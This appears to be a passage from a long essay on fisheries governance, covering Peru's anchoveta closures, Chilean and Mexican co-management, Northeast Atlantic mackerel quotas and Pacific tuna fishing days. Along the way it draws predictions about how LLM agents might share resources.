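The latest assessments show that 13 of the 230 stocks have collapsed. If these assessments are as biased as the older ones were, the number is 24. This projection is less certain than the average error of 11.5%. Edgar and colleagues used the latest estimates both to identify overfished stocks and to judge the older estimates. If a recent estimate is too low by chance, the stock is more likely to count as overfished, and its earlier estimate will look too high. They got similar results when they classified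 stocks by their condition five years earlier, which makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out. No one can check the latest estimates against the true number of fish, either.

In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary published alongside the study, Froese and Pauly (2024) agreed that current models overestimate how productive fish stocks are and how quickly they recover. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (2025) says the study raises serious questions about the models' accuracy, though two of the study's authors had received Pew fellowships. The study's sample consists mostly of well-studied fisheries, so it provides little evidence about places where managers have less data.

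### Vessel quotas and closures in Peru

Permanently closing a large area can protect fish without an accurate count, because boats can never reach part of the stock. Peru uses much smaller closures that last only a few days and are meant to protect young anchoveta, a small fish that factories turn into fishmeal and oil. The anchoveta fishery is the world's largest and accounts for about 8% of the global marine catch.

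Peru has limited the total catch and divided it among vessels since 2009. One vessel had 0.22858% of the 2.8 million tonnes allowed in the first season of 2017, or about 6,400 tonnes. A company can move quota between its own vessels, but to transfer it to another company it must sell the vessel too. As in other catch-share fisheries, crews have little reason to race each other for fish.

The quotas, however, are set in tonnes and don't distinguish young anchoveta from adults. Catching young fish does more harm because they have not finished growing and have more of their breeding years ahead of them. Crews are paid the same price per tonne for fish of any size, so they have no financial reason to avoid the young ones.

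To limit this damage, officials temporarily close areas where boats catch many juveniles (anchoveta shorter than 12 cm). *Information and Spillovers from Targeting Policy in Peru's Anchoveta Fishery* (Englander, 2022) describes how they do it. After each haul, the crew measures about 200 fish and immediately reports the haul's location, tonnage and percentage of juveniles. An official sees these reports on a digital map and draws a rectangle around hauls with too many juveniles. Software then sets the closure's boundaries and duration, which the official can adjust.

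Between 2017 and 2019, officials declared 410 closures off northern and central Peru. Each lasted three to five days, and the average area was 1,328 square kilometres. Most began at midnight and had to be announced by three o'clock the previous afternoon. Officials posted the coordinates online and sent them by email and WhatsApp to fishing companies, which radioed their boats. Boats could legally fish in the area until the closure began, just outside the area during the closure, and inside it again once the closure ended.

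### Did the closures protect young fish?

Boats catch more juveniles near closures than elsewhere, but that alone doesn't show that closures cause the higher catch, because officials close areas with many juveniles. Englander needed to know how many juveniles the boats would have caught there without a closure.

He had records of 246,914 hauls by 806 vessels. Crews had under-reported juveniles, so he corrected their figures using independent inspectors' measurements of the catch at landing. Some companies also gave him records of the full range of fish sizes in their hauls, which the officials didn't have when they decided on closures.

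Englander then identified 973 places and times where boats had fished close together and officials might have declared a closure. He compared places that had similar fish but happened to produce different samples. Suppose 15% of the anchoveta in each of two areas are juveniles, and a crew in each area measures 200 fish. If the first crew finds 40 juveniles and the second finds 20, an official is more likely to close the first area. Englander also adjusted for the date, the location and how much boats had been catching.

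He measured the effect within 50 km of each possible closure, from the announcement until four days after the closure ended.

| Place and time | Change in juveniles caught |
|---|---|
| Inside, after the announcement but before the closure | +1.2 billion |
| Inside, during the closure | −2.2 billion (could be chance) |
| Outside, during the closure | +44 billion |
| Inside, on the first day after the closure | +2.3 billion |
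| Whole area and period, including later days | +58 billion |

The season's catch limit reduces the last figure, because boats that catch more near closures usually have less quota left to use elsewhere. After allowing for this, Englander estimated that closures had increased the total juvenile catch by 46 billion fish, or 48%. Juveniles made up 25% of the catch near closures and 9% elsewhere, so a boat that moved towards a closure to fill its quota caught many more of them.

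### How the announcements changed where boats fished

Searching takes up about a fifth of the time on an anchoveta fishing trip, so knowing where other boats have just caught fish is valuable. On an average day, the chance that any boat would catch anchoveta in a particular square of ocean about 11 km wide was 0.5%. If a boat had caught some there the day before, the chance rose to 31%. A closure announcement showed every company where boats had recently found fish.

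If this information caused the increase, boats that already had it should have responded less. For boats that had fished in the area the day before the announcement, juvenile catch rose by only 0.5%, which could easily be chance. For the others, it rose by 87%. Information from other boats in the same company had a similar effect. The increase was 19% when another of the company's boats had fished there the day before, and 78% when none had.

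The advantage soon disappeared. Hauls near places that officials could have closed were about 11% larger than hauls elsewhere, but hauls near actual closures were no larger than average. Boats apparently kept arriving near closures until fishing there was no better than elsewhere.

The 48% estimate assumes that officials had no other reason to close the richer fishing grounds. They did use discretion, closing only 19% of the possible areas when strict use of their 10% threshold for juveniles would have closed 69%. Areas with and without closures had similar juvenile catches beforehand, after Englander's adjustments, but the closed areas had somewhat larger catches per square kilometre. The different responses of informed and uninformed boats are harder to explain by the officials' choices alone. Bernardi, Zeller and Rotich (2024), in *A Comment on "Information and Spillovers from Targeting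 Policy"*, reproduced the results from Englander's data and code and found that other ways of calculating the margin of error made no important difference. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't test his assumption about the officials.

Peru's regulator had reached the opposite conclusion. It calculated that 174 of the closures had protected more than a million tonnes of juveniles, but did not explain how. Counting only the juveniles that boats leave alone inside a closure would miss the extra ones they catch nearby.

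Longer or larger closures, within the range Peru had tried, did not solve the problem. Englander suggested that Peru instead announce where boats were catching mostly adults. He calculated that this could cut the juvenile catch by 52% if boats responded to the announcements as strongly as they did to closures, an assumption nobody had tested.

### Why public information crowds boats together

Information about fish can make fishing more efficient, but it also matters who receives it. Englander, Karp and Simon (2025) studied this in the same Peruvian fishery in *The value of information in a congested fishery*. In their model, each company combines public information about the best fishing ground, such as satellite data, with private information from its own boats, giving more weight to the more accurate source. Companies want to be near the fish but away from one another, because boats that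 crowd together deplete the local fish and interfere with one another's nets.

Suppose public and private information each have a typical error of 10 km, and the errors are unrelated. A company that wants the most accurate estimate gives them equal weight. It gives public information 80% of the weight if only the public error falls to 5 km, and 20% if only its private error does. The table shows the effects before companies try to avoid one another. Its errors and distances are standard deviations.

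| Information | Error in each company's estimate | Spread among companies |
|---|---|---|
| Both have an error of 10 km | 7.1 km | 5 km |
| Public error falls to 5 km | 4.5 km | 2 km |
| Private error falls to 5 km | 4.5 km | 4 km |

Better private information and better public information bring companies equally close to the fish, but better public information brings them much closer to one another. Using data from the fishery, Englander and colleagues estimated that better private information would make companies better off, while better public information would have almost no effect. They also found that sharing a little private information with everyone could do harm, but sharing much more of it could help. They assumed that the regulator already protects the stock, so their estimates cover crowding and fishing costs, not the danger to young fish.

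### A prediction about shared information

GovSim's agents are told exactly how many fish are in the lake, so its results can't show how agents would behave when managers have to guess. Managers who base a limit on users' success rates will probably set it too high when the resource is shrinking and agents can seek out what remains. For example, an agent that searches for open web pages might keep finding them even as their total number falls. This prediction is wrong if success rates fall as fast as the resource does. It doesn't apply where an owner can measure the remaining supply directly, as with computing capacity.

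If a published restriction reveals something valuable that agents didn't already know, it will probably steer fast, well-informed agents towards what it was meant to protect. An announcement can reach every agent at once, and agents that run on the same model may respond in the same way. Shorter notice would prevent little of this if agents behave like Peru's boats, because the boats caught most of the extra juvenile fish in the waters around a closure after it had begun.

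The prediction about restrictions is wrong if use rises no more near a restricted resource than near a similar unrestricted one. If agents that already knew about the resource respond as strongly as those that did not, something other than the information in the announcement must be attracting them. Agents might also avoid the surrounding area if their instructions tell them to respect a restriction's purpose, whereas Peru's crews had a strong financial incentive to fish right up to the boundary.

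## Co-management in Chile and the Gulf of California

Officials set the rules for the fisheries off Newfoundland and Peru. In co-managed fisheries, fishers help set the rules and can draw on what they know about the stock and one another. Many groups have done this well. Their weakness is that they can rarely exclude outsiders without the government's help.

### Scores for 130 fisheries

The broadest evidence comes from a 2011 study of 130 co-managed fisheries in 44 countries by Nicolas Gutiérrez, Ray Hilborn and Omar Defeo. They used scientific papers, reports and interviews to score each fishery on eight outcomes, such as more abundant fish, sustainable catches, higher prices and a stronger community. The University of Washington, where Gutiérrez was a doctoral student, published the distribution of scores.

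| Positive outcomes, out of eight | Share of fisheries |
|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 40% |
| 4 or 5 | 25% |
| 2 or 3 | 18% |
| 0 or 1 | 17% |

Strong local leadership was the best predictor of a high score, followed by individual or community quotas, social cohesion and protected areas. Fisheries with more of these features also tended to score higher.

All 130 fisheries were co-managed, so the scores can't show whether they did better than fisheries that governments run alone. The sample may also make co-management look more successful than it is, because researchers are more likely to write about successes. Suppose 200 communities try co-management and 80 succeed, a success rate of 40%. If researchers write up half the successes and a quarter of the failures, 40 of the 70 published cases, or 57%, are successes.

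Leadership is also hard to score separately from success. Resilience's *In novel approach to fisheries, fishermen manage the catch* describes an effective leader as someone who has earned the respect of competitors and doesn't use the position for private gain. Gutiérrez said that leaders in some fisheries mostly served themselves and were ineffective. Someone who already knows that a fishery has thrived may be more likely to describe its leader as respected.

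A later review found similar results but had many of the same weaknesses. *A systematic review of co-managed small-scale fisheries* (D'Armengol, Prieto Castillo and colleagues, 2018) examined 91 cases from 37 countries. About 76% had positive outcomes, 17% had mixed results and 7% failed to meet their goals. One documented improvement could be enough for a case to count as positive, and it was often in how many fishers took part in decisions.

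There was less evidence about the fish. Only 29 of the 91 cases reported whether the species had become more or less abundant. Abundance increased in 20, decreased in five and stayed the same in four. Only 23 cases included a comparison with places outside the scheme, and many relied on what fishers remembered or believed. D'Armengol and colleagues acknowledge that they reviewed only academic work in English, so their sample is probably biased towards well-studied projects. They also had too little information on leadership to confirm that it matters most. In their data, the range of interests represented in the partnership was the variable most closely associated with good results.

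Based on both reviews, co-management can probably work in many different places. To find out why it works or fails, we need cases in which researchers measured the stock and observed how people responded to the rules.

### Chile's rights to the sea floor

The loco, a large edible sea snail sometimes called Chilean abalone, is Chile's most valuable shellfish. Until the late 1980s anyone could take it, and divers depleted it. In 1988, fishers, scientists and the government agreed to reserve four kilometres of coast at one cove for local fishers. Fishers at other coves copied the experiment, and Chile turned it into a national system of territorial use rights for fisheries (TURFs). By 2017 the government had awarded 803 of these areas (Franco-Meléndez, Tam and colleagues, 2021, *Integrating human and ecological dimensions*).

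An organisation of local fishers, usually a union or cooperative, holds each area. It must first describe the shellfish there and submit a management plan. It then hires consultants to survey the stock, generally once a year, and the national fisheries undersecretariat authorises a catch limit based on the survey. The members decide when to take the catch. Since nobody else may legally fish there, they can wait for a good price. Some groups harvest their whole year's limit in a single day.

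The members also do most of the guarding, by patrolling the coast and reporting poachers to the authorities. Outside the TURFs, the national fisheries service is responsible for enforcement, but it patrols only occasionally. In central Chile, these open-access areas make up about 70% of the coast. Licensed divers may take most shellfish there, but fishing for loco outside the TURFs has been illegal since 1993.

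### Loco inside and outside the fishers' areas

Andreu-Cazenave, Subida and Fernandez (2017), in *Exploitation rates of two benthic resources across management regimes in central Chile*, compared how fast loco died in TURFs, open-access areas and a small no-fishing reserve. They inferred death rates from the sizes of the animals present, because few loco grow large where many die each year. If 100 young loco settle on a reef each year and 20% of the survivors die annually, 41 of each year's group will be alive after four years, compared with 13 if 40% die annually.

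The table sets the death rate in the reserve at 100. The figure for TURFs is calculated from the other two comparisons the researchers report.

| Area | Loco fishing | Loco death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | Illegal | 100 |
| TURFs | Legal, up to the catch limit | About 135 |
| Open-access areas | Illegal | 192 |

Loco in the reserve die mostly of natural causes, so fishing probably accounts for most of the difference in death rates between the reserve and the other areas. If so, fishing killed loco more than twice as fast where nobody enforced a fishing ban as where fishing was legal and local fishers had a reason to guard the catch limit.

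Keyhole limpets, another shellfish that divers sell, are easier to compare because fishing for them is legal in both the TURFs and the open-access areas. Their death rate in the TURFs was close to that in the reserve, but it was twice as high in the open-access areas.

These comparisons come from 37 kilometres of coast and mainly from one year, 2013. The two coves with TURFs had well-organised unions that had run their areas for about two decades, so they are better than a typical case. Even there, loco death rates differed greatly between TURFs. Fishers also tend to guard areas near their cove more closely because patrolling them costs less. A remote TURF, or one held by a divided union, might not protect its loco nearly as well.

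According to Franco-Meléndez and colleagues, the system has met few of its goals in the Biobío region, further south, and some organisations have abandoned their areas. Surveyed fishers there were unhappy about poaching, low profits and conflicts inside and outside their areas. Areas near cities had received more public money but were easier for poachers to reach.

### How much loco divers take illegally

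Divers have a reason to lie about poaching, so Oyanedel, Keim and colleagues (2018), in *Illegal fishing and territorial user rights in Chile*, used the randomised response technique. It lets researchers estimate how many divers poach without learning whether any particular diver does. In one common version, each diver privately rolls a die, says "yes" on a one, says "no" on a six, and otherwise answers truthfully. If 600 divers take part, about 100 will roll a one and about 100 will roll a six, leaving about 400 who answer truthfully. If 300 divers say "yes", about 200 of those answers are truthful admissions, so roughly half the divers poach.

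The researchers estimated that legal landings made up only 14–30% of all the loco that divers took, which means divers took roughly two to six kilograms illegally for every legal one. This method still depends on divers trusting the procedure and remembering how much they caught, but divers who don't trust it would normally underreport their illegal catch. By this estimate, official landings leave out most of the catch, so they are a poor basis for judging Chile's system.

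Outsiders and independent poachers did some of the poaching, but Oyanedel and colleagues also found evidence that some fishers' associations had authorised their own members to poach inside their TURFs. Such an association might still control who fishes and hold their catch to a limit of its own, but it would be breaking the government's limit, and the government's biologists would have no record of the extra catch. An exclusive right gives a group a reason to protect its stock but not to report its catch honestly.

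Fishers who do want to stop poachers often get little help. Katrina Davis surveyed members of Chilean TURFs to find out why many made no effort to detect or report poaching. Her co-author David Pannell explains the result in *Why do fishers in Chile put up with poachers?* on Pannell Discussions. The survey covered fear of violence, the cost of patrols and reluctance to report other people, but the fishers mainly blamed the government. The navy and the fisheries service did not always come when called, and the courts treated poaching as a minor offence, so fishers had little reason to patrol if poachers could soon return.

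According to *Improving detectability of illegal fishing activities across supply chains*, the fisheries service has over 900 staff and an annual budget of about US$40 million. It has to police a coast more than 4,000 kilometres long, as well as the large industrial fleets. Davis's survey records what fishers believed, and fishers who neglect their patrols might prefer to blame somebody else. But their explanation fits the high death rate of loco in the areas that only the government patrols.

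Policing by fishers can fade quickly. Stevens, Frank and Kramer (2015), in *Do Social Networks Influence Small-Scale Fishermen’s Enforcement of Sea Tenure?*, interviewed the same fishermen around a Nicaraguan lagoon in 2011 and 2012. Crews from a town about 40 kilometres away were fishing there illegally, with three or four times as many nets as most local fishermen used. Local authorities could not afford regular patrols and went out only after complaints. The researchers scored each man on how often he had confronted or reported the intruders. The average score fell in all four communities, although in one the change could have been due to chance. How much a man's friends and fishing partners had done the year before helped explain what he did, which suggests that enforcement can decline as people see others give it up.

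### The reserves at Puerto Peñasco

Unlike the fishers in Chile, a group of divers in north-western Mexico had no legal right to their area, but they managed very well without one for two years. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) follows the group before, during and after this success.

The 22 members of a cooperative in Puerto Peñasco, a port on the Gulf of California, dived for rock scallops and black murex snails. In 1998, local divers asked researchers for help studying the shellfish. In 2002, the divers closed about 30% of their fishing grounds, in two reserves near the port and one around San Jorge Island, further out to sea. They chose the sites themselves and did not wait for government approval. They also banned snail fishing in early summer and required every member to help monitor the stock.

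The cooperative could confiscate a boat or expel a member but rarely needed to. Someone would usually mention an offence at a meeting without naming the culprit, who could assume that others knew. This spared both sides, because divers thought being known as an accuser was as bad as being known as a cheat. When a direct accusation was necessary, a respected older diver made it. The group held 15 meetings in two years, and at least 80% of the members attended each one.

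Monitoring also limited suspicion. Rumours of poaching spread easily, but divers who had surveyed a reserve could report that the shellfish were still there. Poaching was easy to detect because a freshly taken scallop leaves a bright white shell on the rock. Secret fishing was also difficult because the coastal reserves were visible from shore and a trip to the island usually meant staying overnight. The researchers confirmed only 13 cases of poaching in at least 2,000 fishing trips.

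Within two years, the density of young scallops rose by up to 40.7% in the coastal reserves and 20.6% in the areas still open to fishing. The density of young murex snails in the fished areas more than tripled. The scallops that divers caught were also about 20% heavier on average. A good breeding season could have produced part of this increase, but models of the local currents suggested that young shellfish were drifting out of the reserves. When the researchers interviewed 18 of the divers in early 2004, before giving them the monitoring results, over 85% said the reserves had helped.

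### How the arrangement broke down

News of the island's shellfish reached other ports, and around June 2004 divers began making the eight-hour boat trip from more than 300 kilometres away to fish there.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2002 | The cooperative sets up its reserves |
| 2002 to spring 2004 | Nearly all divers keep to the rules, and the shellfish increase |
| About June 2004 | Outsiders start fishing at the island |
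| Within a month | The island's shellfish fall by half |
| Within two months | Every member has fished in the reserves |
| June 2004 to December 2005 | Only one of six meetings has enough members to make decisions |
| Summer 2006 | The government grants the cooperative exclusive rights to the scallops |

The local divers confronted the outsiders at least three times. They considered using force but decided against it because they had no legal right to the reserves and could have been prosecuted. Earlier, the navy and the local fisheries office had helped patrol the island three times as a favour to people they knew. By 2004 the government had replaced the head of the fisheries office, who was local, and the help had stopped.

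The divers who knew the island best then decided to fish it before the outsiders took everything. To see why, suppose a diver can take 100 kilograms of scallops now or leave them to grow to 130 by next year. If nobody else fishes them, waiting gains 30 kilograms. If outsiders will take half, only 65 kilograms will be left, so the diver does better to take 100 now. In this example, waiting stops being worthwhile once outsiders are likely to take more than about 23% of the scallops.

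Rule-breaking then spread to the coastal reserves, where no outsider had fished. Members who fished near the shore saw others landing large catches from the island and expected prices to fall, so they had a reason to sell quickly. Fewer than 10% of the members had broken the reserve rule in the three years before the outsiders came, and more than 90% broke it in the six months afterwards. Compliance with the summer ban on snail fishing and the duty to help monitor the stock fell in the same way.

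Many of the divers were friends or relatives. Those ties had kept them honest, but now made it harder to restore order. Nearly everyone had broken a rule, so nobody was in a position to accuse anyone else. Some stopped attending meetings so they could avoid one another.

Cudney-Bueno and Basurto could not separate the effects of the outsiders, the change of officials and the lack of legal recognition, because all three occurred at about the same time. Legal recognition seems to have mattered. After the government gave the cooperative exclusive rights to the scallops in 2006, with a catch limit and closed areas, the divers resumed monitoring and came to meetings again. But the researchers heard about this recovery from a colleague, and they give no figures for the stock after 2006. Cudney-Bueno had also helped run the project, so he knew the group unusually well but had a stake in how others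 judged the project.

### Does government support really matter?

Resilience, however, reports that the study of 130 fisheries found support from local authorities to be one of the least important features of successful fisheries. Hilborn attributed this to many central governments having no money for fisheries and little influence over what happens on the water.

His explanation also gives a reason why the result may be misleading. If most governments give little real support, a comparison of fisheries will include few that show what strong support can do. A fishery that no outsider wants to enter can also succeed without any support. Puerto Peñasco was in that position until 2004, and a researcher who scored it before then would have recorded a success without legal recognition. Commenting on the 130 fisheries, the marine scientist Boris Worm worried mainly that illegal or foreign fishing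 could undo such local successes.

In the review of 91 cases, nine partnerships had ended. Five were development projects that were always meant to be short, three stopped because the government did not support them, and one could not cope with natural swings in the stock. Lack of support thus explains three of the four unplanned endings, though three cases are too few to measure how much support matters. Chile's experience suggests that the degree of support matters too. Its fishers have legal rights but unreliable help, and the result is more loco than under open access but also a lot of poaching.

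### Leaders, friends and competitors

Researchers often group trust, friendship and a habit of cooperation under the name "social capital". At Puerto Peñasco these ties supported the rules at first but later protected the people who broke them, so their presence alone doesn't reliably predict how a group will behave. *The importance of interplay between leadership and social capital in shaping outcomes* compared six Chilean TURFs and similarly found that social capital as a whole did not predict success well. The better-performing areas had active leaders and members who agreed about penalties. Six areas are too few to establish a general rule, but the finding about leaders matches the much larger study of 130 fisheries.

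Exactly who talks to whom may matter more. Barnes, Bodin and colleagues (2019), in *Social-ecological alignment and ecological conditions in coral reefs*, studied five fishing communities along about 100 kilometres of the Kenyan coast. All five could exclude outsiders and had closed part of their reef. They also had monitors who answered to the community and penalties that increased with the seriousness of the offence, as Ostrom's principles recommend. Yet their reefs differed in fish biomass and in the variety of roles the fish played in the ecosystem.

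The researchers asked fishers to name up to ten people with whom they exchanged advice about fishing and its management. They used the fishers' gear to work out who competed for the same species. Competitors were more likely to be in contact than expected by chance in three communities but not in the other two, even though people there formed about as many ties overall. Fish biomass was higher in the first three communities.

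This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Barnes and colleagues report a 3% probability that chance alone would produce such a large difference in biomass, but they appear to count only differences in the direction they expected. Counting both directions, the probability is about 6%. The difference in the variety of fish is much less likely to be due to chance. They found no significant difference in fishing pressure or in how many people lived within reach of the reefs, but comparing three places with two would miss all but very large differences. On average, their measure of human pressure was more than twice as high in the two communities with fewer fish.

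The rules also differed slightly. The three communities with more fish had agreed to restrict harmful gear, and the other two had not. One of those two also had no way to settle disputes. Barnes and colleagues think that competitors who talk find it easier to agree on such rules, so the two communities may have lacked them because their competitors lacked contact. But the gear restrictions alone might explain the extra fish, whatever made them possible. Still, the five communities shared most of the recommended institutions, including the power to exclude outsiders, and got different results.

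### A prediction about rules that agents make themselves

If a group of LLM agents makes its own rules for a shared resource, the rules will probably hold only while the group can exclude outsiders and has the support of an outside authority. The outsiders would be agents whose operators never accepted the rules. The authority would usually be whoever owns the resource or runs the platform, since they can close accounts. The agents in GovSim had no way to expel the greedy newcomer.

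Agents may need this support sooner than the divers did. Outsiders took two years to hear about San Jorge Island and had to travel eight hours to reach it, whereas an operator can start new agents in moments. The divers also feared losing reputations they had built over decades. An agent that begins each task with no memory of the last has no reputation to lose unless somebody records its conduct and shows the record to the others.

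In Puerto Peñasco, the outsiders took shellfish and also gave the members a reason to abandon their own rules, even in reserves that the outsiders had left alone. A test with agents should therefore record whether the original members start to overuse the resource after newcomers arrive, and whether they stop when the newcomers are removed. The prediction is wrong if groups that can't exclude anyone keep to their rules just as well as groups that can, or if an authority's support makes no difference once outsiders have arrived.

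## Fish shared between countries: Atlantic mackerel and Pacific tuna

The divers at Puerto Peñasco eventually got exclusive rights from their government, but countries that share a stock have no government above them to grant such rights. Each country controls fishing within 200 nautical miles of its own coast, but fish cross these boundaries. The Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas* explains that on the high seas, which lie beyond these zones, countries are rarely forced to stop their own boats from fishing illegally.

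Year after year, the countries that fish for Northeast Atlantic mackerel have caught more than scientists advised. In the western Pacific, a group of small island states has limited tuna fishing and earned far more money as a result.

### How an accepted limit turns into excessive quotas

Mackerel swim through the waters of six "coastal states": the EU, the Faroe Islands, Greenland, Iceland, Norway and the UK. Russia also fishes for them, mostly on the high seas. Each autumn the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, advises on the next year's total catch.

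In *North East Atlantic quota sharing agreement in urgent need*, the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which certifies sustainable fisheries, says the states usually agree that the total should follow the advice but can't agree how to divide it. Each then sets its own quota, and the quotas add up to more than the total.

This can happen even if every country sincerely supports the limit. Suppose three countries accept a limit of 100 tonnes. They could divide it by past catches or by where the fish are now, and each country prefers the method that gives it more.

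| Country | Share by past catches | Share by location of the fish | Quota it sets itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 130 |

The real figures look similar. The table shows them in thousands of tonnes, using data from ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025). The quotas include unused amounts that countries carried over from the year before.

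| Year | Advised catch | Sum of quotas | Actual catch | Quotas above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 81% |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 838 | 12% |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 18% |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 41% |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 49% |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 52% |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 34% |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (forecast) | 32% |

Rule-breaking by crews can't explain much of this, because the recorded catch exceeded the combined quotas only in 2018. Secrecy between governments doesn't explain it either, since all six coastal states agreed to keep exchanging figures on their quotas and catches, according to a record the Scottish Government published in *Management of shared fish stocks*. Baird Maritime reports that the total catch limit for 2025 matched the scientific advice, but the national quotas added up to a third more than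 that limit.

Tradable quotas within a country don't solve the problem either. An Icelandic quota owner who persuades Iceland to catch less has no assurance that Norway or the Faroe Islands will leave the extra fish alone.

### Why a moving stock reopened the shares

In 2006, about 10% of the mackerel catch came from the Norwegian Sea and the waters around Iceland, the Faroe Islands and East Greenland. That share rose to 41% by 2010 and nearly half by 2014. Scientists have suggested that the fish moved north and west because the water was warmer and the growing stock was searching for food.

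Iceland's boats caught only 4,000 tonnes of mackerel in 2006, but 112,000 in 2008 and 159,000 in 2011. Shares based on past catches would have given Iceland almost nothing, although large numbers of mackerel were now feeding in its waters. The countries that had long fished mackerel saw no reason to give up their shares to a newcomer.

In 2014, the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands agreed on shares of the mackerel catch, but Iceland, Greenland and Russia stayed outside the agreement. It lapsed at the end of 2020, when the UK left the EU's fisheries policy and began to negotiate for itself. Norway's catch then rose from 212,000 tonnes in 2020 to 294,000 in 2022, and the Faroese catch rose from 69,000 to 176,000 by 2023. Scientists had lowered the catch they recommended in each of those years.

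Catch records are an imperfect guide to where the fish went, since boats go where their governments let them. A country that expects a future deal to reward recent catches also has a reason to catch more now. The governments have set up a Coastal States Working Group (2024) to report on where mackerel live, but agreeing on a map would not settle how much each country's share should depend on where the fish live and how much on past catches.

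### The 2026 cut

In September 2025, ICES advised a mackerel catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 70% less than its advice for 2025. It estimated the spawning stock, the weight of fish old enough to breed, at 2.74 million tonnes, below the critical limit of 3.07 million. That limit is the lowest level from which the stock had produced plenty of young fish. New assessment methods also contributed to the change in advice.

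The advice aimed for a 50% chance that the stock would be above the critical limit in 2027. ICES estimated a 39% risk that the stock would still be below the limit with no fishing, and a 79% risk if countries repeated their 2025 catch.

Most members of the commission that regulates high-seas fishing in the Northeast Atlantic rejected an EU call to follow the scientific advice, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic*. In December, the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the UK made a deal without the EU or Greenland. Their *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets a total catch of 299,010 tonnes, which ICES had listed as an alternative with a 57% risk.

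| Party | Share of 299,010 tonnes | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 30.55% | 91,300 |
| Norway | 26.40% | 78,900 |
| Faroe Islands | 12.00% | 35,900 |
| Iceland | 10.50% | 31,400 |
| All four | 79.45% | 237,600 |

These four quotas alone exceed the total catch ICES had advised for all parties by 36%. Russia set itself another 67,548 tonnes, which brings the sum above the agreed 299,010 tonnes without counting the EU or Greenland.

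The deal still required a large cut. The four parties' new quotas were 63% below the roughly 638,000 tonnes they had caught in 2024. The arrangement runs through 2028 and then continues until one of them gives a year's notice. But the record sets no penalty for leaving, and it can't bind the countries that didn't sign.

Other countries then tried to restrict Russia's fishing. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports that the regional commission capped Russia's high-seas catch at 1,495 tonnes from 28 August 2026. Boats from other member countries may not refuel Russian vessels carrying more than that or take fish from them at sea. The EU, the UK and Iceland also closed their ports to such vessels, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026).

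Russia has usually taken about 90% of its mackerel on the high seas, so these rules could affect its fleet. But they don't affect most of the overfishing, because Russian boats took only 9% of the total catch in 2024.

### The advice and talks for 2027

On 30 September 2026, ICES advised a mackerel catch of no more than 352,938 tonnes for 2027, twice its previous figure. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) describes the same advice as a cut of 11%, because countries were on course to catch about 400,000 tonnes in 2026.

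The spawning stock had reached 3.2 million tonnes, slightly above the critical limit. Strong (2026) reports in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* that Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, argued that this vindicated the countries that had set the 2026 total. But ICES had earlier forecast a spawning stock of only 2.78 million tonnes in 2026, even if nobody fished that year, so the catch that countries chose can't explain why the new estimate was so much higher.

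In *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, the scientist Are Salthaug attributes this to a fair number of two-year-old mackerel joining the spawning stock and to a smaller catch, about half that of 2025. He warns that even if countries followed the new advice, the stock would have a 33% risk of falling below the critical limit in 2028.

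Before the autumn talks, all the coastal states except the EU asked ICES to test rules that would allow some fishing even when the stock is below safe limits. Their request, *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules*, cites the need to balance the stock's recovery against social and economic concerns. Such rules could make it easier to agree on a total catch, but they don't determine each state's share. When the advice came out, there was still no agreement on shares that covered all six coastal states.

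### Selling days of tuna fishing

The Parties to the Nauru Agreement are the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. Their waters contain some of the world's richest fishing grounds for skipjack, the tuna most often sold in cans. Large boats, many from Asia and the United States, surround whole schools with a net called a purse seine.

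The countries used to limit the number of boats. In 2007, they began to limit the number of days that boats could fish, under the Vessel Day Scheme. Tokelau, a New Zealand territory, also takes part. The scheme has four main parts:

1. The members set a yearly total, in recent years about 45,000 days for purse-seine boats.
2. They divide the days among themselves, taking account of past fishing and of how much tuna each country's waters hold.
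3. Each member sells its days to fishing companies or trades them with other members.
4. No member may sell days to foreign fleets below a common minimum price, which rose from $5,000 in 2011 to $8,000 in 2015.

Satellite tracking shows whether a boat is in a member's waters, and observers on board record its fishing. A boat longer than 80 metres uses up one and a half days for each day it fishes, while one shorter than 50 metres uses half a day.

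Skipjack move too, but the members can trade fishing days instead of renegotiating their shares each time. In El Niño years, warm water spreads east and the tuna follow it, away from Papua New Guinea and towards Kiribati. Suppose one country has 6,000 days but can sell only 4,000 because fish have left its waters, while another could sell fleets 2,000 more days than it has. If the second country buys the spare days for $4,000 each and resells them for $8,000, both make $8 million and the total number of days stays the same.

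Trading can't solve every such problem. Scientists expect climate change to push more skipjack towards the high seas, where the members have no fishing days to sell.

Revenue from the scheme rose from about $60 million in 2010 to roughly $500 million a year by the end of the decade. At the minimum price, 45,000 days would bring in $360 million, so many must have sold for considerably more. High tuna prices early in the decade helped, but the members had also stopped competing to offer the cheapest licences.

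There is less evidence that the scheme protected the fish. A 2022 assessment estimated that the spawning stock of skipjack was about half what it would have been without fishing, and found no overfishing. But skipjack grow quickly and can breed at about a year old, and they were not depleted before the scheme began. In the scheme's early years, some members also allowed more fishing than their shares permitted. The scheme may have stopped fishing from growing to a harmful level, but there are no identical waters without the scheme to compare with these.

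### Why a fishing day catches more each year

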